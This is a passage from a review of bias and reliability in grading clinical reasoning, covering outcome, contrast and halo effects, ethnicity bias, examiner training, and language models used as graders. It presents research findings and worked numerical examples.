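An outcome can also correct the judge's own beliefs. A supervisor who did not know that a clot can look like pneumonia may learn it from the patient who got worse. How much the supervisor should learn depends on what was already known. One death after an operation with a well-established 8% death rate should hardly change the estimate of its risk, but one death after a new operation with no track record could change the estimate a lot.

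The experiments on bias give everyone the same account of the decision, which removes most of these justifications. The trainee could have done nothing about the difference in marks that remains.

### Does hiding the outcome work?

Hiding the outcome removes its influence on the rating, as the groups that received no outcome show, but it does not make reviewers agree. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, discusses a British study in which 93 clinicians rated the care in three cases after reading that the patient had recovered or died. The outcome strongly affected the ratings in two cases but made no clear difference in the third, a case of chest pain. The ratings for that case still ranged from "very poor" to "excellent".

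Gentler remedies have a poor record. van Sassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning reviewers about the bias did not prevent it. In their own study, supervisors marked each case again after writing feedback, but this chance to reflect did not change the gap in marks between cases that ended well and cases that ended badly. Aiyer and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which people showed less outcome bias after researchers drew their attention to what the decision makers had intended.

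Choosing better reviewers is not an easy solution either. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the bias was concentrated in particular physicians. Seniority made no difference in the British study, nor did years of experience in the newer Dutch one. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people to judge three hospital incidents that had ended in little or no harm, severe harm or death. They concluded that experts in patient safety were less biased than other participants, though not immune. But the experts looked much like everyone else when recommending punishment. The share of experts who recommended a punitive response rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death, compared with 25% to 34% among the public. There were only 41 experts, so their figures are imprecise.

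van Sassen and colleagues argue that supervisors should not hide outcomes in daily practice, because knowing them leads to more specific feedback about the process. Their experiment does not establish this. All the supervisors knew an outcome, so there was no comparison with feedback written without one, and bad endings produced more criticism without making the comments as a whole significantly more specific. Their other suggestion is more useful, which is to separate the numerical mark from the written feedback. A supervisor could record the mark before learning how the case ended, and then use the outcome to teach.

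Hiding the outcome would be difficult on a ward where the supervisor also treats the patient. It is easier in a formal review, where someone can remove the outcome from the record before the reviewers see it. In an exam, hiding the correct diagnosis could make the marking worse, because the examiner usually needs it to judge whether the candidate considered the right diseases. The same conflict arises when people who label the steps of an AI model's solution can see the correct answer.

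Hiding the outcome from reviewers also can't correct for how cases are chosen for review. Plaum and colleagues note that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases that end badly, and so miss poor care that happened to turn out well. In the Dutch records, a hospital that reviewed only the diagnostic errors would have examined 28 of the 163 records in which the internists found a fault.

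## What else about the examiner or the setting sways the mark?

Other things can sway examiners even when they don't know how a case ended. In experiments, British doctors marked the same trainee lower after watching good trainees than after watching poor ones, and doctors in Ottawa marked trainees higher after reading good reports of them than after reading bad ones. The evidence on bias by ethnicity and sex is more mixed. Most of this research concerns whole encounters with patients, where reasoning is only part of what examiners mark.

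### The trainee who came before

In 2011, a British research group asked 41 attending physicians (senior doctors who supervise trainees) to mark videos of first-year doctors interviewing new patients. The researchers randomly assigned 20 physicians to watch three good performances and 21 to watch three poor ones. Everyone then marked the same three borderline performances from 1 (well below expectations) to 6 (well above), where 3 meant borderline.

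The good performances might have acted as an anchor and pulled the later marks up. Instead, the physicians seemed to judge by comparison. They gave the borderline trainees an average of 2.7 after good performances and 3.4 after poor ones, a difference of 0.67 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.07). Their marks translate into these verdicts:

| Verdict on a borderline performance | After three good performances | After three poor performances |
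|---|---|---|
| Fail | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| In between | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Pass | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

Researchers call this a contrast effect. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) later reported that, in the experiment in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, the effect explained 24% of the variation in marks, while differences in how strictly the physicians marked explained 18%. Those shares would probably be smaller in an ordinary exam, where examiners rarely see a run of only good or only poor candidates.

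The physicians used the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise, a form for marking a trainee's encounter with a patient. Only one of the seven headings in the British version, "critical judgement", comes close to reasoning. The others include history taking, communication and professionalism. The experiment therefore shows a bias in marks for a patient interview, and the effect on marks for reasoning alone could be larger or smaller.

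The same group then tried to weaken the effect. In *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013) showed senior doctors the same videos from best to worst or from worst to best. The average mark was 2.97 when the best came first and 3.50 when the worst came first. To bring the typical trainee to mind, the researchers also asked what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better. The answers averaged 57% with the best first and 43% with the worst first. The doctors' confidence in their marks was unrelated to the effect, so an exam board could not find the affected marks by asking examiners how sure they were.

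A single earlier performance can sway the mark. *Relatively speaking* (Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, 2015) compared marks from doctors who had just watched another video with marks from doctors who had seen nothing beforehand. A borderline performance scored 2.96 after a good one, compared with 3.55 when seen first. A good performance scored 5.01 after a poor one, compared with 4.36 when seen first. The tone of the written comments shifted in the same way, so the earlier video changed the doctors' impression of the performance, not just how they turned that impression into a number.

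### Does it happen in real exams?

Records from real assessments show a weaker pattern of the same kind. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, examined a British clinical assessment and a set of structured interviews at the University of Alberta. Candidates tended to score lower when the three candidates before them had scored higher, and this relationship explained up to 11% of the variation in marks.

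The 2022 study was better controlled. During a real exam for 113 students at Keele University, examiners also marked videos between live students. Some examiners saw a given video after stronger students and others saw it after weaker ones. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. This difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to a contrast effect.

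The exam's design may have protected the students from contrast effects, since examiners had the correct diagnosis and prompts specific to each task. Or the preceding students may have been too similar to the ones in the videos to create much contrast. Among the preceding students, those labelled "stronger" averaged a clearly good standard only 30% of the time, and those labelled "weaker" averaged a fail only 36% of the time. The Keele result is good evidence that contrast effects are not universal, but it can't be applied with much confidence to exams where very strong and very weak candidates follow one another.

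Where the effect does occur, adding examiners may not remove it, because a borderline candidate who follows a strong one around the whole circuit could lose marks at every station. But differences in stringency tend to average out as a candidate meets more examiners.

Marks can also drift during a session. The Keele examiners gave the same videos 19.9 on average early in the session and 18.6 late. But Yeates and colleagues found no significant decline when they analysed all the marks from the exam, including those for live students. They also describe three earlier studies. Marks rose over the session in one, fell in another, and showed no general trend in the third. An exam board therefore can't apply a standard correction for tired examiners.

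### One impression, several marks

Examiners usually mark several aspects of a performance, and their impression of one can affect their marks for the others. In *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) describe this halo effect as a failure to distinguish between independent aspects of what a student does. For example, an examiner may give a higher mark for diagnosis because the student communicates well, or let a first impression affect every mark.

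Suppose a student deserves high marks for taking and summarising a history but low marks for the differential diagnosis and the plan. In this invented example, the halo moves each mark halfway towards the examiner's general impression:

| Item | Deserved mark | Examiner's impression is the student's average (3.5) | Examiner's impression comes from a fluent opening (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 | 4.25 | 5 |
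| Summary | 5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Plan | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 17 |

In the third column, the total is right but the student's weakness is harder to see. In the last column, the student also gains three undeserved points. Both halo effects make the scoring sheet look more internally consistent.

*The influence of candidates' physical attributes on assessors' ratings in clinical practice* (Sam, Reid and colleagues) cites a model in which examiners form a general impression first and work out the separate marks afterwards, the reverse of how a scoring sheet is meant to be used. An examiner quoted in *OSCE rater cognition* (Hyde, Fessey and colleagues, 2022) described something similar. This doctor gave great weight to how students interact with patients and admitted that when they do it well, "I'm less likely to notice small issues", such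 as a missed question. Memory may also contribute. *Exploring the Relationship between Examiners' Memories for performances, domain separation* (Yeates and McCray) points out that examiners must remember what they saw until the performance ends.

Examiners can score two skills separately when a student is much better at one than the other. For *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, Yeates, Woolf and colleagues filmed actors playing one student with good knowledge and poor communication, and another with the opposite profile. Examiners gave the first 5.6 out of 7 for knowledge and 2.5 for communication, and the second 3.0 and 5.7. Any halo effect was therefore too weak to hide the difference between the skills. But the items on a reasoning rubric, such as the differential diagnosis and the explanation of the leading diagnosis, are much more alike and probably harder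 to score separately.

Examiners can also revise their first impressions. *Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity* (Steinmann, Otto and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch experiment in which 81 physicians marked students after one minute and again after five. Marks rose by more than 2 points out of 10 when a student started badly and finished well, and fell by more than 3 when a student started well and finished badly. Asking for two marks, which an ordinary exam doesn't do, may have encouraged the physicians to reconsider.

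### What the examiner already knows

Supervisors sometimes tell the next supervisor how a trainee has been doing. In *How Biased Are You?*, Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects marks. They divided 42 faculty members and senior trainees at the University of Ottawa into groups that received positive, negative or no information about past performance before marking six videos. Average marks were 5.97 after positive information and 5.29 after negative, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations.

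Suspecting that the study was testing for bias evidently did not prevent participants from being biased. Of 28 participants asked afterwards, 22 had guessed what the study was about, yet half of the 28 thought the information had not influenced them.

Information about the same trainee pulls the mark towards it, which is the opposite of the contrast effect, where other trainees' performances push the mark away from theirs. Using a trainee's history can be reasonable when a supervisor is deciding how closely to watch that trainee, but it causes trouble when each mark is supposed to be separate evidence. If a supervisor in June lowers a mark because of a mistake the trainee made in May, a committee that reads both months' marks will count the mistake twice.

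Chong and colleagues also report that examiners are more generous to students they know, and that examiners working together are influenced by the marks of whoever they see as the leader. So when two examiners give the same mark, one of them may not have judged independently.

### Ethnicity and sex

In 1994, ten students failed their clinical finals at the University of Manchester. All were men with Asian surnames who had passed their written exams, according to BioMed Central. The case raised suspicions of discrimination that were hard to prove or disprove. In the UK, ethnic minority students score lower on average in machine-marked exams as well as clinical ones, so a gap in clinical marks doesn't by itself show that examiners are biased.

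McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013), in *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, looked for bias in individual examiners. They returned to PACES, the UK physicians' exam in which two examiners independently mark the same performance. For each examiner, they calculated how far that examiner's marks fell below those of all the colleagues who marked alongside them. They then compared this gap between white and non-white candidates, and between male and female candidates.

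Suppose an examiner marks white candidates 0.1 points below colleagues and non-white candidates 0.3 points below. The examiner is strict with everyone, but the extra 0.2 points could indicate ethnic bias. As a check on the method, McManus and colleagues also compared candidates with odd and even registration numbers, which should make no difference. The results for up to 1,790 examiners were:

| Type of difference | Examiners flagged at the usual 5% level | Still flagged after correction for the number of tests | Correlation with the same examiners' results in a revised exam |
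|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency | 25.2% | 61 | 0.40 |
| Candidate's sex | 8.5% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Candidate's ethnicity | 9.6% | 3 | 0.15 |
| Odd or even number | 6.2% | 0 | 0.01 |

Only one examiner was still flagged for ethnic bias in both versions of the exam. That examiner was non-white and gave relatively higher marks to non-white candidates.

A flag shows that an examiner differs from colleagues in a way that chance is unlikely to explain, but not why. McManus and colleagues call such results "consistent with" bias and doubt that a court would accept them as proof. The lack of flags is even weaker evidence that examiners are unbiased. Because there were so many examiners, the correction required a result that chance would produce about 3 times in 100,000, so the method could easily miss small biases. Some may exist, given the slight excess of flags before correction and the weak correlation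 between the two exams.

The method also can't detect a bias that all examiners share. If they all marked non-white candidates half a point too low, no one would stand out. The same problem limits a study of the UK general practitioners' exam, described in Pulse's *MRCGP examiners ‘do not favour their own’, claims study*. The study found no sign that examiners favoured their own group, whereas Aneez Esmail had concluded from earlier research on the exam that racial discrimination might be one cause of higher failure rates.

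Directly comparing the marks of white and non-white candidates is an unreliable way to detect examiner bias. When McManus and colleagues used only one examiner's marks from each pair, a very large number of examiners appeared to favour white candidates. Most of these were probably false positives, because the two groups also score differently on exams that no examiner marks.

### Experiments with matched performances

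Researchers can detect a shared bias by having actors of different ethnicities play the same student. The trial with the contrasting students used British Asian and white actors and 159 examiners. Both groups of actors averaged 3.1 overall and 3.9 for knowledge and communication. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 points out of 7. Yeates and colleagues also found no difference in the examiners' written feedback.

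In a later experiment, Brown, Khavandi and colleagues (2024) showed 160 examiners videos of white, Asian, black and Chinese candidates. The black and Chinese candidates scored lower than the white candidate at the fail level (by medians of 2.5 points and 1 point, respectively) but higher at the borderline level (by 2 and 3 points).

Brown, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, found a similar pattern among 163 people who play patients in medical exams. The black candidate scored lower at the fail level, and the black and Chinese candidates scored higher at the borderline level. The researchers suggest that raters may give minority candidates the benefit of the doubt.

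A simpler possible explanation is that the white actor at the borderline level gave a weaker performance. A different white actor played each level, and at the borderline level all three non-white actors received higher median marks than the white one, although the Asian actor's lead was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked the videos and found no difference that should have affected the marks, but with only one actor per ethnic minority group, they could not separate the effect of ethnicity from that of the individual actor.

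In the Dutch experiment, Steinmann and colleagues found no significant ethnic difference in first impressions. But the physicians changed their marks more for students of Turkish or Moroccan origin. The change was 2.53 points against 2.07 when the student improved, and 3.44 against 3.05 when the student got worse. Closer scrutiny of minority students could explain this, and it would help some of them and hurt others.

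Sam and colleagues found that competent candidates with tattoos, purple hair or a Liverpool accent did not score significantly lower than one without these features, and the candidate with purple hair scored slightly higher. Overall, the experiments don't show a uniform penalty for minority students, but they used few actors and short video sessions.

### Are examiners' differences errors?

Hyde and colleagues describe three views of why examiners differ, which Gingerich and others set out in 2014. Examiners may be trainable, fallible or "meaningfully idiosyncratic".

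The first view is that examiners differ because they haven't learned the standard or don't apply it correctly. In support, Chong and colleagues report that untrained examiners give higher marks than trained ones, and that training reduced disagreement about communication skills. But Hyde and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a training workshop improved only the examiners' confidence.

The second view is that human attention and memory limit what any examiner can do. Contrast effects are the best evidence for it, because no marking standard makes a trainee's grade depend on who was examined before them. If this view is right, changing the conditions in which examiners mark will achieve more than teaching them the standard.

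The third view is that a complex performance supports several reasonable readings. It draws on 2011 work by Kogan and others, which suggested that scoring sheets usually lose much of what an examiner takes from an encounter. *Comparatively salient*, by Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates, tested for shared readings by having 45 people group similar comments that doctors had written about three videos. This grouping revealed only three or four distinct versions of each performance. Which version a doctor gave accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in marks, though the lowest figure fell just short of statistical significance.

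In the poor performance, for instance, the trainee leaned back in her chair and left decisions to the senior doctor. Most of the doctors judging her thought she was uninterested, while others thought she was calm and knew her limits. They disagreed because they interpreted the same behaviour differently, not because of random slips.

But the doctors' readings depended on the previous video, not only on long experience. Most doctors who saw the borderline performance first described the history as reasonably thorough, but only one did after watching a good performance. Gingerich and colleagues leave open whether this made the judgement worse, since a good example might help an examiner notice what is missing.

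Some examiners deliberately depart from the mark scheme. Hyde and colleagues interviewed 31 senior doctors in England, Scotland and Ireland, who thought aloud while watching videos of students. Many considered the exams artificial and looked for signs that a student had spent time with real patients. One experienced examiner said, "We all probably have our favourite things", and admitted giving them more or less weight than the checklist did. Less experienced examiners tended to follow the instructions more closely. The study included only nine less experienced examiners, and the examiners did not use a checklist, so it can't show how much these habits change real marks.

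The interviews also show why the third view should be neither accepted nor rejected wholesale. One examiner would always reward a student who asked a patient "what did the doctor give you last?", even if the question wasn't on the sheet. That is a defensible use of expertise. Another excused a student's omissions, saying "I'm sure he would normally do the other things", which gives credit for reasoning and actions that nobody saw. Both decisions raise the mark, so an exam board would need the examiners' reasons to tell them apart.

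## Do training, rubrics and machine grading make the judgements better?

In randomised trials, training examiners has produced small and inconsistent gains. Better scoring forms can raise agreement more clearly, but they can also make examiners harsher or lead them to reward the wrong things. Language models sometimes agree with examiners about as well as examiners agree with one another, though in one such study both levels of agreement were very low.

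Training, rubrics and machine grading could reduce random disagreement between examiners or a bias that all examiners share. Averaging more marks also reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't reduce a shared bias. Most trials measure how closely examiners agree, which can't reveal a shared bias.

### Training examiners on examples

*Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) describes four kinds of training. Rater error training warns examiners about habits such as leniency and the halo effect. Behavioural observation training has them record what a trainee did instead of forming an overall impression. Performance dimension training explains what belongs under each heading of the form. Frame-of-reference training, which researchers have studied most, also shows examiners what a performance at each level looks like.

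Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, tested a frame-of-reference session that took about 35 minutes, short enough to run just before an exam. Examiners watched a student discuss asthma treatment with a patient and gave a mark out of 27. They then saw the mark that a panel of experienced examiners had agreed on, with a brief explanation. They did this for one excellent performance and one borderline one, and spent ten minutes discussing with colleagues the differences between their marks and the panel's.

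The trial had 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools. Of these, 87 went through the session before marking two new videos, and 84 marked the new videos without it:

| | With the session | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the average mark, all examiners | 3.02 points | 2.51 points |
| The same for "outlying" examiners, borderline student | 3.02 points | 4.70 points |
| Agreed with the panel that the borderline student failed | 37% | 21% |
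| Agreed with the panel that the good student passed | 89% | 94% |

The differences in the first and last rows were not statistically significant, so the session did not bring examiners closer together overall. It did roughly double the odds that an examiner would fail the borderline student, but 63% of the trained examiners still passed a student whom the panel had failed.

Those 63% may have been right. The panel's final mark for this student was 15, but its members' marks ranged from 10 to 21, and the examiners in the trial gave 18.3 on average. The session led more examiners to agree with the panel's verdict. That helps a board that wants a single standard, but the trial could not show that the panel had chosen the right standard.

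The result for outlying examiners is weaker than it looks. Yeates and colleagues labelled examiners as outliers if their mark for the first video they saw was far from the average. For the trained group, this was a practice video. For the untrained group, it was one of the two videos used to measure the results, so the same extreme mark could both label an examiner an outlier and increase the measured gap between outliers and the average. That would make the untrained outliers look worse than the trained ones.

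### Longer programmes

Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and considered only one to be high-quality, a 2004 trial by Eric Holmboe and others. The trial gave senior physicians a four-day workshop on marking trainees' encounters with patients. Vergis and colleagues report that agreement improved and that the gain lasted eight months, but Yeates and colleagues report that the physicians became harsher and the range of their marks changed little. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because physicians whose marks are about as spread out as before have not come much closer to agreeing.

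*Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (Kogan, Dine and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger trial by some of the same researchers. The trial randomised 94 physicians who supervise trainees, of whom 77 finished. The trained group attended sessions in person and then did online exercises spaced over time. Both groups assessed ten scripted videos before and after the training period, and judged how much supervision each trainee needed. At follow-up, 58.1% of the trained physicians' supervision ratings were accurate, compared with 49.7% in the untrained group.

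The physicians also wrote comments, and those with training made more observations that were accurate (6.14 on average, against 4.33) and more that were inaccurate (3.53 against 2.41). The training evidently led physicians to write more, but just under two-thirds of the observations were accurate in both groups. Kogan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to "inappropriate stringency", meaning that the trained physicians criticised things that were acceptable.

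By contrast, the workshop that improved only the examiners' confidence combined all four kinds of training. Thirty-one clinic supervisors marked videos at the start and again four weeks later. The ICC went from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting to attend. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and it favoured those still waiting. The asthma session also made examiners slightly more confident that their marks would match other people's, but overall the marks matched no better. An exam board therefore can't judge its training by asking examiners whether it helped.

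### Why the trials disagree

Vergis and colleagues found no benefit from training in any of four studies of technical skills such as suturing. Of ten studies on other skills, four were positive, but two of those measured the quality of supervisors' written reports, not whether their marks agreed. In one large negative trial, *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills*, Noel, Herbers and colleagues tested an instructional video and a structured form with 203 physicians at 12 hospitals. Vergis and colleagues could not pool the studies because they differed too much. They contrast these results with a 1994 meta-analysis of 29 studies from outside medicine, in which training was moderately effective and frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most.

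Part of the disagreement comes from studies with no untrained group, which tend to overstate the benefit of training. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC among people rating doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. Some of that increase may have come from practice with an unfamiliar form. In the workshop trial, the ICC for supervisors' marks of real encounters also rose, from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after. But the typical error in a mark barely changed, so the ICC may have risen only because the later trainees differed more from one another.

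Researchers also measure different things. Some ask whether examiners agree with one another, while others ask whether they agree with an expert panel, and training can change one without the other. Suppose three examiners give a performance 5, 6 and 7, and training makes each of them one point harsher:

| | Marks | Gap between highest and lowest | Average error if the panel's mark is 5 | Average error if the panel's mark is 7 |
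|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After training | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

The examiners agree no better than before. Whether they have become more accurate depends entirely on whether they were too lenient to begin with.

Harsher marking is one of the more consistent effects of training. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found it in several. In one, physicians attended a 90-minute workshop four days before marking videos of 242 students. They marked more harshly than untrained colleagues but no more accurately. In another, examiners who had attended a three-hour workshop failed more students and varied more in their marks. A likely reason is that group discussion draws attention to faults examiners would otherwise miss or forgive.

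The effect of training also depends on the examiners' existing skill and experience. Thampy and colleagues describe an experiment with 36 physical therapists, some of whom joined two 90-minute online discussions of sample performances. The trained therapists were more accurate immediately afterwards and a month later, but those who had been accurate from the start gained nothing. Kogan and colleagues likewise suggest that the least skilled raters may benefit most. In interviews about an earlier version of the benchmarking session, some experienced examiners dismissed the panel's mark when they found its justification unconvincing.

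The studies don't show that longer or more recent training works better. Thampy and colleagues found mixed results immediately after training, no gains at four days or two months, and gains at one month. The length of training wasn't consistently related to its effect either. Yeates and colleagues still suspect that the total amount matters, because their own 35-minute training had less success than the roughly six hours that Kogan's group spread over three months. But the two trials had different examiners and outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

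### Changing the form

A board can change the assessment form as well as the examiners. Raters agreed more with the redesigned IDEA tool, but they had also practised together, so a randomised trial gives better evidence of a form's effect. In such a trial, *Evaluation of a novel assessment form for observing medical residents*, Donato, Pangaro and colleagues (2008) found a kappa of 0.52 among physicians using their new form and 0.30 among those using the usual one. If chance agreement were 50%, they would agree on 76% of judgements instead of 65%. Physicians with the new form also wrote down nearly twice as many evaluative observations (10.8 against 5.7). However, Donato and colleagues warn that the form may make marking too severe.

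Adding points to a scale doesn't have the same effect. *Does scale length matter?* (2009) compared five-point and nine-point versions of the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise. Examiners agreed to a similar extent on both, but the nine-point marks seemed more accurate. A longer scale gives examiners more ways to differ by a point, but it also lets them record finer distinctions.

Hyde and colleagues cite research showing that longer checklists can overload examiners, who then rely on memory or concentrate on the parts of a performance they personally value. A checklist meant to remove idiosyncratic judgement can therefore reintroduce it. Some of the doctors Hyde's team interviewed complained that checklists had no place for their most important judgements. One remembered students who handled a station brilliantly but "didn't excel for that because there was no box". Another described a candidate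 who did not inspire confidence as a doctor but would have passed under the marking system. Examiners can also agree perfectly on a score that penalises experts, as the thoroughness checklists showed.

Some designers instead word the scale in terms supervisors use at work, such as whether a trainee can manage without direct supervision. This should make agreement easier, since supervisors make that decision every day. But in the trial by Kogan and colleagues, about half of the untrained physicians' supervision ratings were inaccurate, and a small Japanese study found little agreement on a similar scale.

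In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues had two clinical educators independently mark 40 transcripts. Each transcript contained a junior doctor's interview with a simulated patient, followed by the doctor's assessment and plan. Agreement between the educators (ICC) was only 0.13 to 0.17 on the three of six headings that used supervision wording. It was 0.26 on the clinical reasoning heading, which had levels such as explaining only the main diagnosis rationally. The headings cover different skills, so this is not a fair test of the wording, but the familiar supervision wording did not guarantee agreement.

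### Language models as examiners

In January 2026, Hirosawa and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, mark the same transcripts using the marking scheme but no sample marks. An earlier study, *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025), tested several versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a narrower task, history taking. The models and two people with medical expertise scored transcripts of 83 conversations between 21 German medical students and fictional patients, using the eight-item history-taking scale by Fürstenberg and colleagues.

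| What they marked | ICC between the two human examiners | ICC between a model and the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning during history taking (Jung and colleagues) | 0.45 | GPT-4o: 0.41 to 0.57; the smaller GPT-4o mini: below 0.20 |
| Whole performance (Hirosawa and colleagues) | 0.14 | Gemini: 0.22; GPT-5.2: 0.04 |
| Clinical reasoning only (Hirosawa and colleagues) | 0.26 | Gemini: 0.19; GPT-5.2: 0.05 |

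At its best, GPT-4o seems to have agreed with the examiners more than they agreed with each other. But Jung and colleagues also compared the models with the average of the two examiners' marks, which contains less random error than either examiner's marks alone. If two examiners agree at 0.45, an equally good third examiner should agree with their average at about 0.53. The top figure of 0.57 is therefore consistent with a model that marks about as well as another examiner, and isn't clear evidence that it marks better. The Japanese figures have a similar problem, because they compare the models' marks with a consensus the two educators reached after discussion.

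The Japanese ICCs also count any constant gap between markers as disagreement. On the six-point scale, Gemini averaged 1.09 points below the educators' consensus and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.50 below. The two educators also differed, with one averaging 1.12 points above the other before they conferred. Gemini ranked the transcripts better than its ICC suggests, with a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus. The correlation for GPT-5.2 was only 0.31, so adding a constant to its marks would not have fixed them.

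One model's leniency may not carry over to the next. Hirosawa and colleagues had previously found that GPT-4 overrated students' clinical reasoning, while the newer models rated junior doctors lower than the educators did. Every version that Jung and colleagues tested was more lenient than the human raters. Telling the models to act as experts tended to raise their marks further and did not improve agreement. Still newer models have since replaced all of these, and a board would have to test its own model on its own candidates.

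Models can score very consistently and still differ from examiners. In the German study, most versions gave similar scores when they marked the same student twice (ICCs of 0.76 to 0.87), and the GPT-4o versions agreed closely with one another (0.77 to 0.91). For an item on whether a student's questions suggested specific causes, the models' scores agreed with one another but not with the human raters' scores. The models may all have interpreted the item in the same unintended way. If so, averaging the scores of eight versions of one model would not remove the error, just as averaging examiners' scores does not remove a bias they share.

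### Training a model on examiners' marks

Neither study fitted its models to examiners' marks. Doing so would probably raise agreement, but it would also teach the model any bias the examiners share. Suppose each examiner's mark is the sum of three unrelated parts:

- the quality of the reasoning, with a variance of 1
- a bonus for fluent writing that all examiners give alike, with a variance of 0.5
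- the examiner's own random error, with a variance of 0.5

Given enough marks, the model learns to predict the first two parts, because both follow patterns in the text. It can't predict the random errors, which cancel out. The correlations would then be:

| Who marks | Correlation with one examiner's marks | Correlation with the true quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Another examiner | 0.75 | 0.71 |
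| The model fitted to examiners' marks | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| A perfect judge of reasoning | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The fitted model is better than a single examiner because it has no random error. But a board that chose its marker by agreement with examiners would rank the perfect judge last. The model scores higher on agreement partly because it has learned to reward fluency, as examiners do.

To detect this problem, the board would need a test that doesn't treat the examiners' marks as the truth, because more marks from the same kind of examiner would not reveal it. For example, the board could give the model pairs of notes with the same reasoning, one fluent and one clumsy, and check whether the model's marks differ. Researchers have used matched performances in the same way to look for bias in human examiners.

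### What each remedy can fix

Some of the strongest evidence supports remedies that don't try to change the examiners. Adding cases and examiners makes a verdict more reliable, and boards can adjust scores statistically for harsh or lenient marking. Yeates compared groups of examiners using videos that all the groups had marked. Adjusting for the differences between groups changed the pass/fail result for up to 16% of students, depending on the pass mark.

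| Remedy | Effect on random disagreement | Effect on shared bias | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference training | Little overall; may help with borderline candidates | Can move examiners towards a panel's standard, right or wrong | Moderate: several randomised trials with conflicting results |
| A more structured form | Reduces it | Not shown to reduce it; can add a bias towards thoroughness or severity | Moderate for agreement: one randomised trial and several weaker studies |
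| A language model given only the marking scheme | Repeats its own marks consistently; agreement with examiners varies widely | Can replace the examiners' bias with its own | Weak: two small studies of older models |
| A language model fitted to examiners' marks | Reduces it | Preserves it | Follows from the method of fitting; the two studies did not test it |
| More cases, with different examiners | Reduces it, along with luck in which cases a candidate gets | None | Strong |
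| Statistical correction for stringency | Reduces stable differences between examiners, but not chance errors | None | Strong: large sets of real exam marks |
| Hiding how the case turned out | Little | Removes outcome bias, but not other biases | Strong: experiments with identical cases |

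## How well do experts grade reasoning written by AI models?

Physicians agree fairly well about a model's reasoning when they can judge it against a scoring sheet or an accepted standard of care. Agreement can fall almost to chance when the question is open-ended and the criteria are broad, as it did among five cardiac surgeons who judged models' answers to such questions. In mathematics and code, where a step is more often plainly right or wrong, experts can agree almost perfectly. Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies. The findings about human raters should stay relevant longer than the findings about the models, although newer models probably make mistakes that are harder to catch.

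### Full marks from two physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, on several clinical tasks. For the emergency patients they used the finished version, o1, along with GPT-4o. Two physicians marked the answers to each task:

| What the physicians marked | Exact agreement | Kappa |
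|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, with Revised-IDEA | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 |
| Answers about how to manage five patients | not given | 0.71 |
| Lists of possible diagnoses for published puzzle cases | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| Lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients, from models and doctors | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |
| Answers to six diagnostic cases | not given | 0.42 |
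| Which tests to order next in the puzzle cases | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 |

The first row is the most relevant to how the model set out its reasoning. At four stages of each teaching case, o1-preview summarised the patient's problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified them. The kappa of 0.89 depends on very few answers, because o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of the 80, so it is not clearly better than the ICC of 0.84 that the New York panel reached on doctors' notes.

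When raters find fault with very few answers, one or two answers can change kappa a lot. As a simplified example, suppose each mark is only "perfect" or "not perfect", and two raters agree on 79 of 80 answers. If the answer they disagree about is the only one that either of them faulted, kappa is 0. If they also both fault one other answer, kappa is 0.66, and if they both fault two others, it is 0.79. The real kappa used the full scale and gave more weight to larger disagreements, but it too depends on a handful of answers. It is good evidence that both physicians found the expected parts in the model's text, but weak evidence that they could tell a well-reasoned answer from a poor one.

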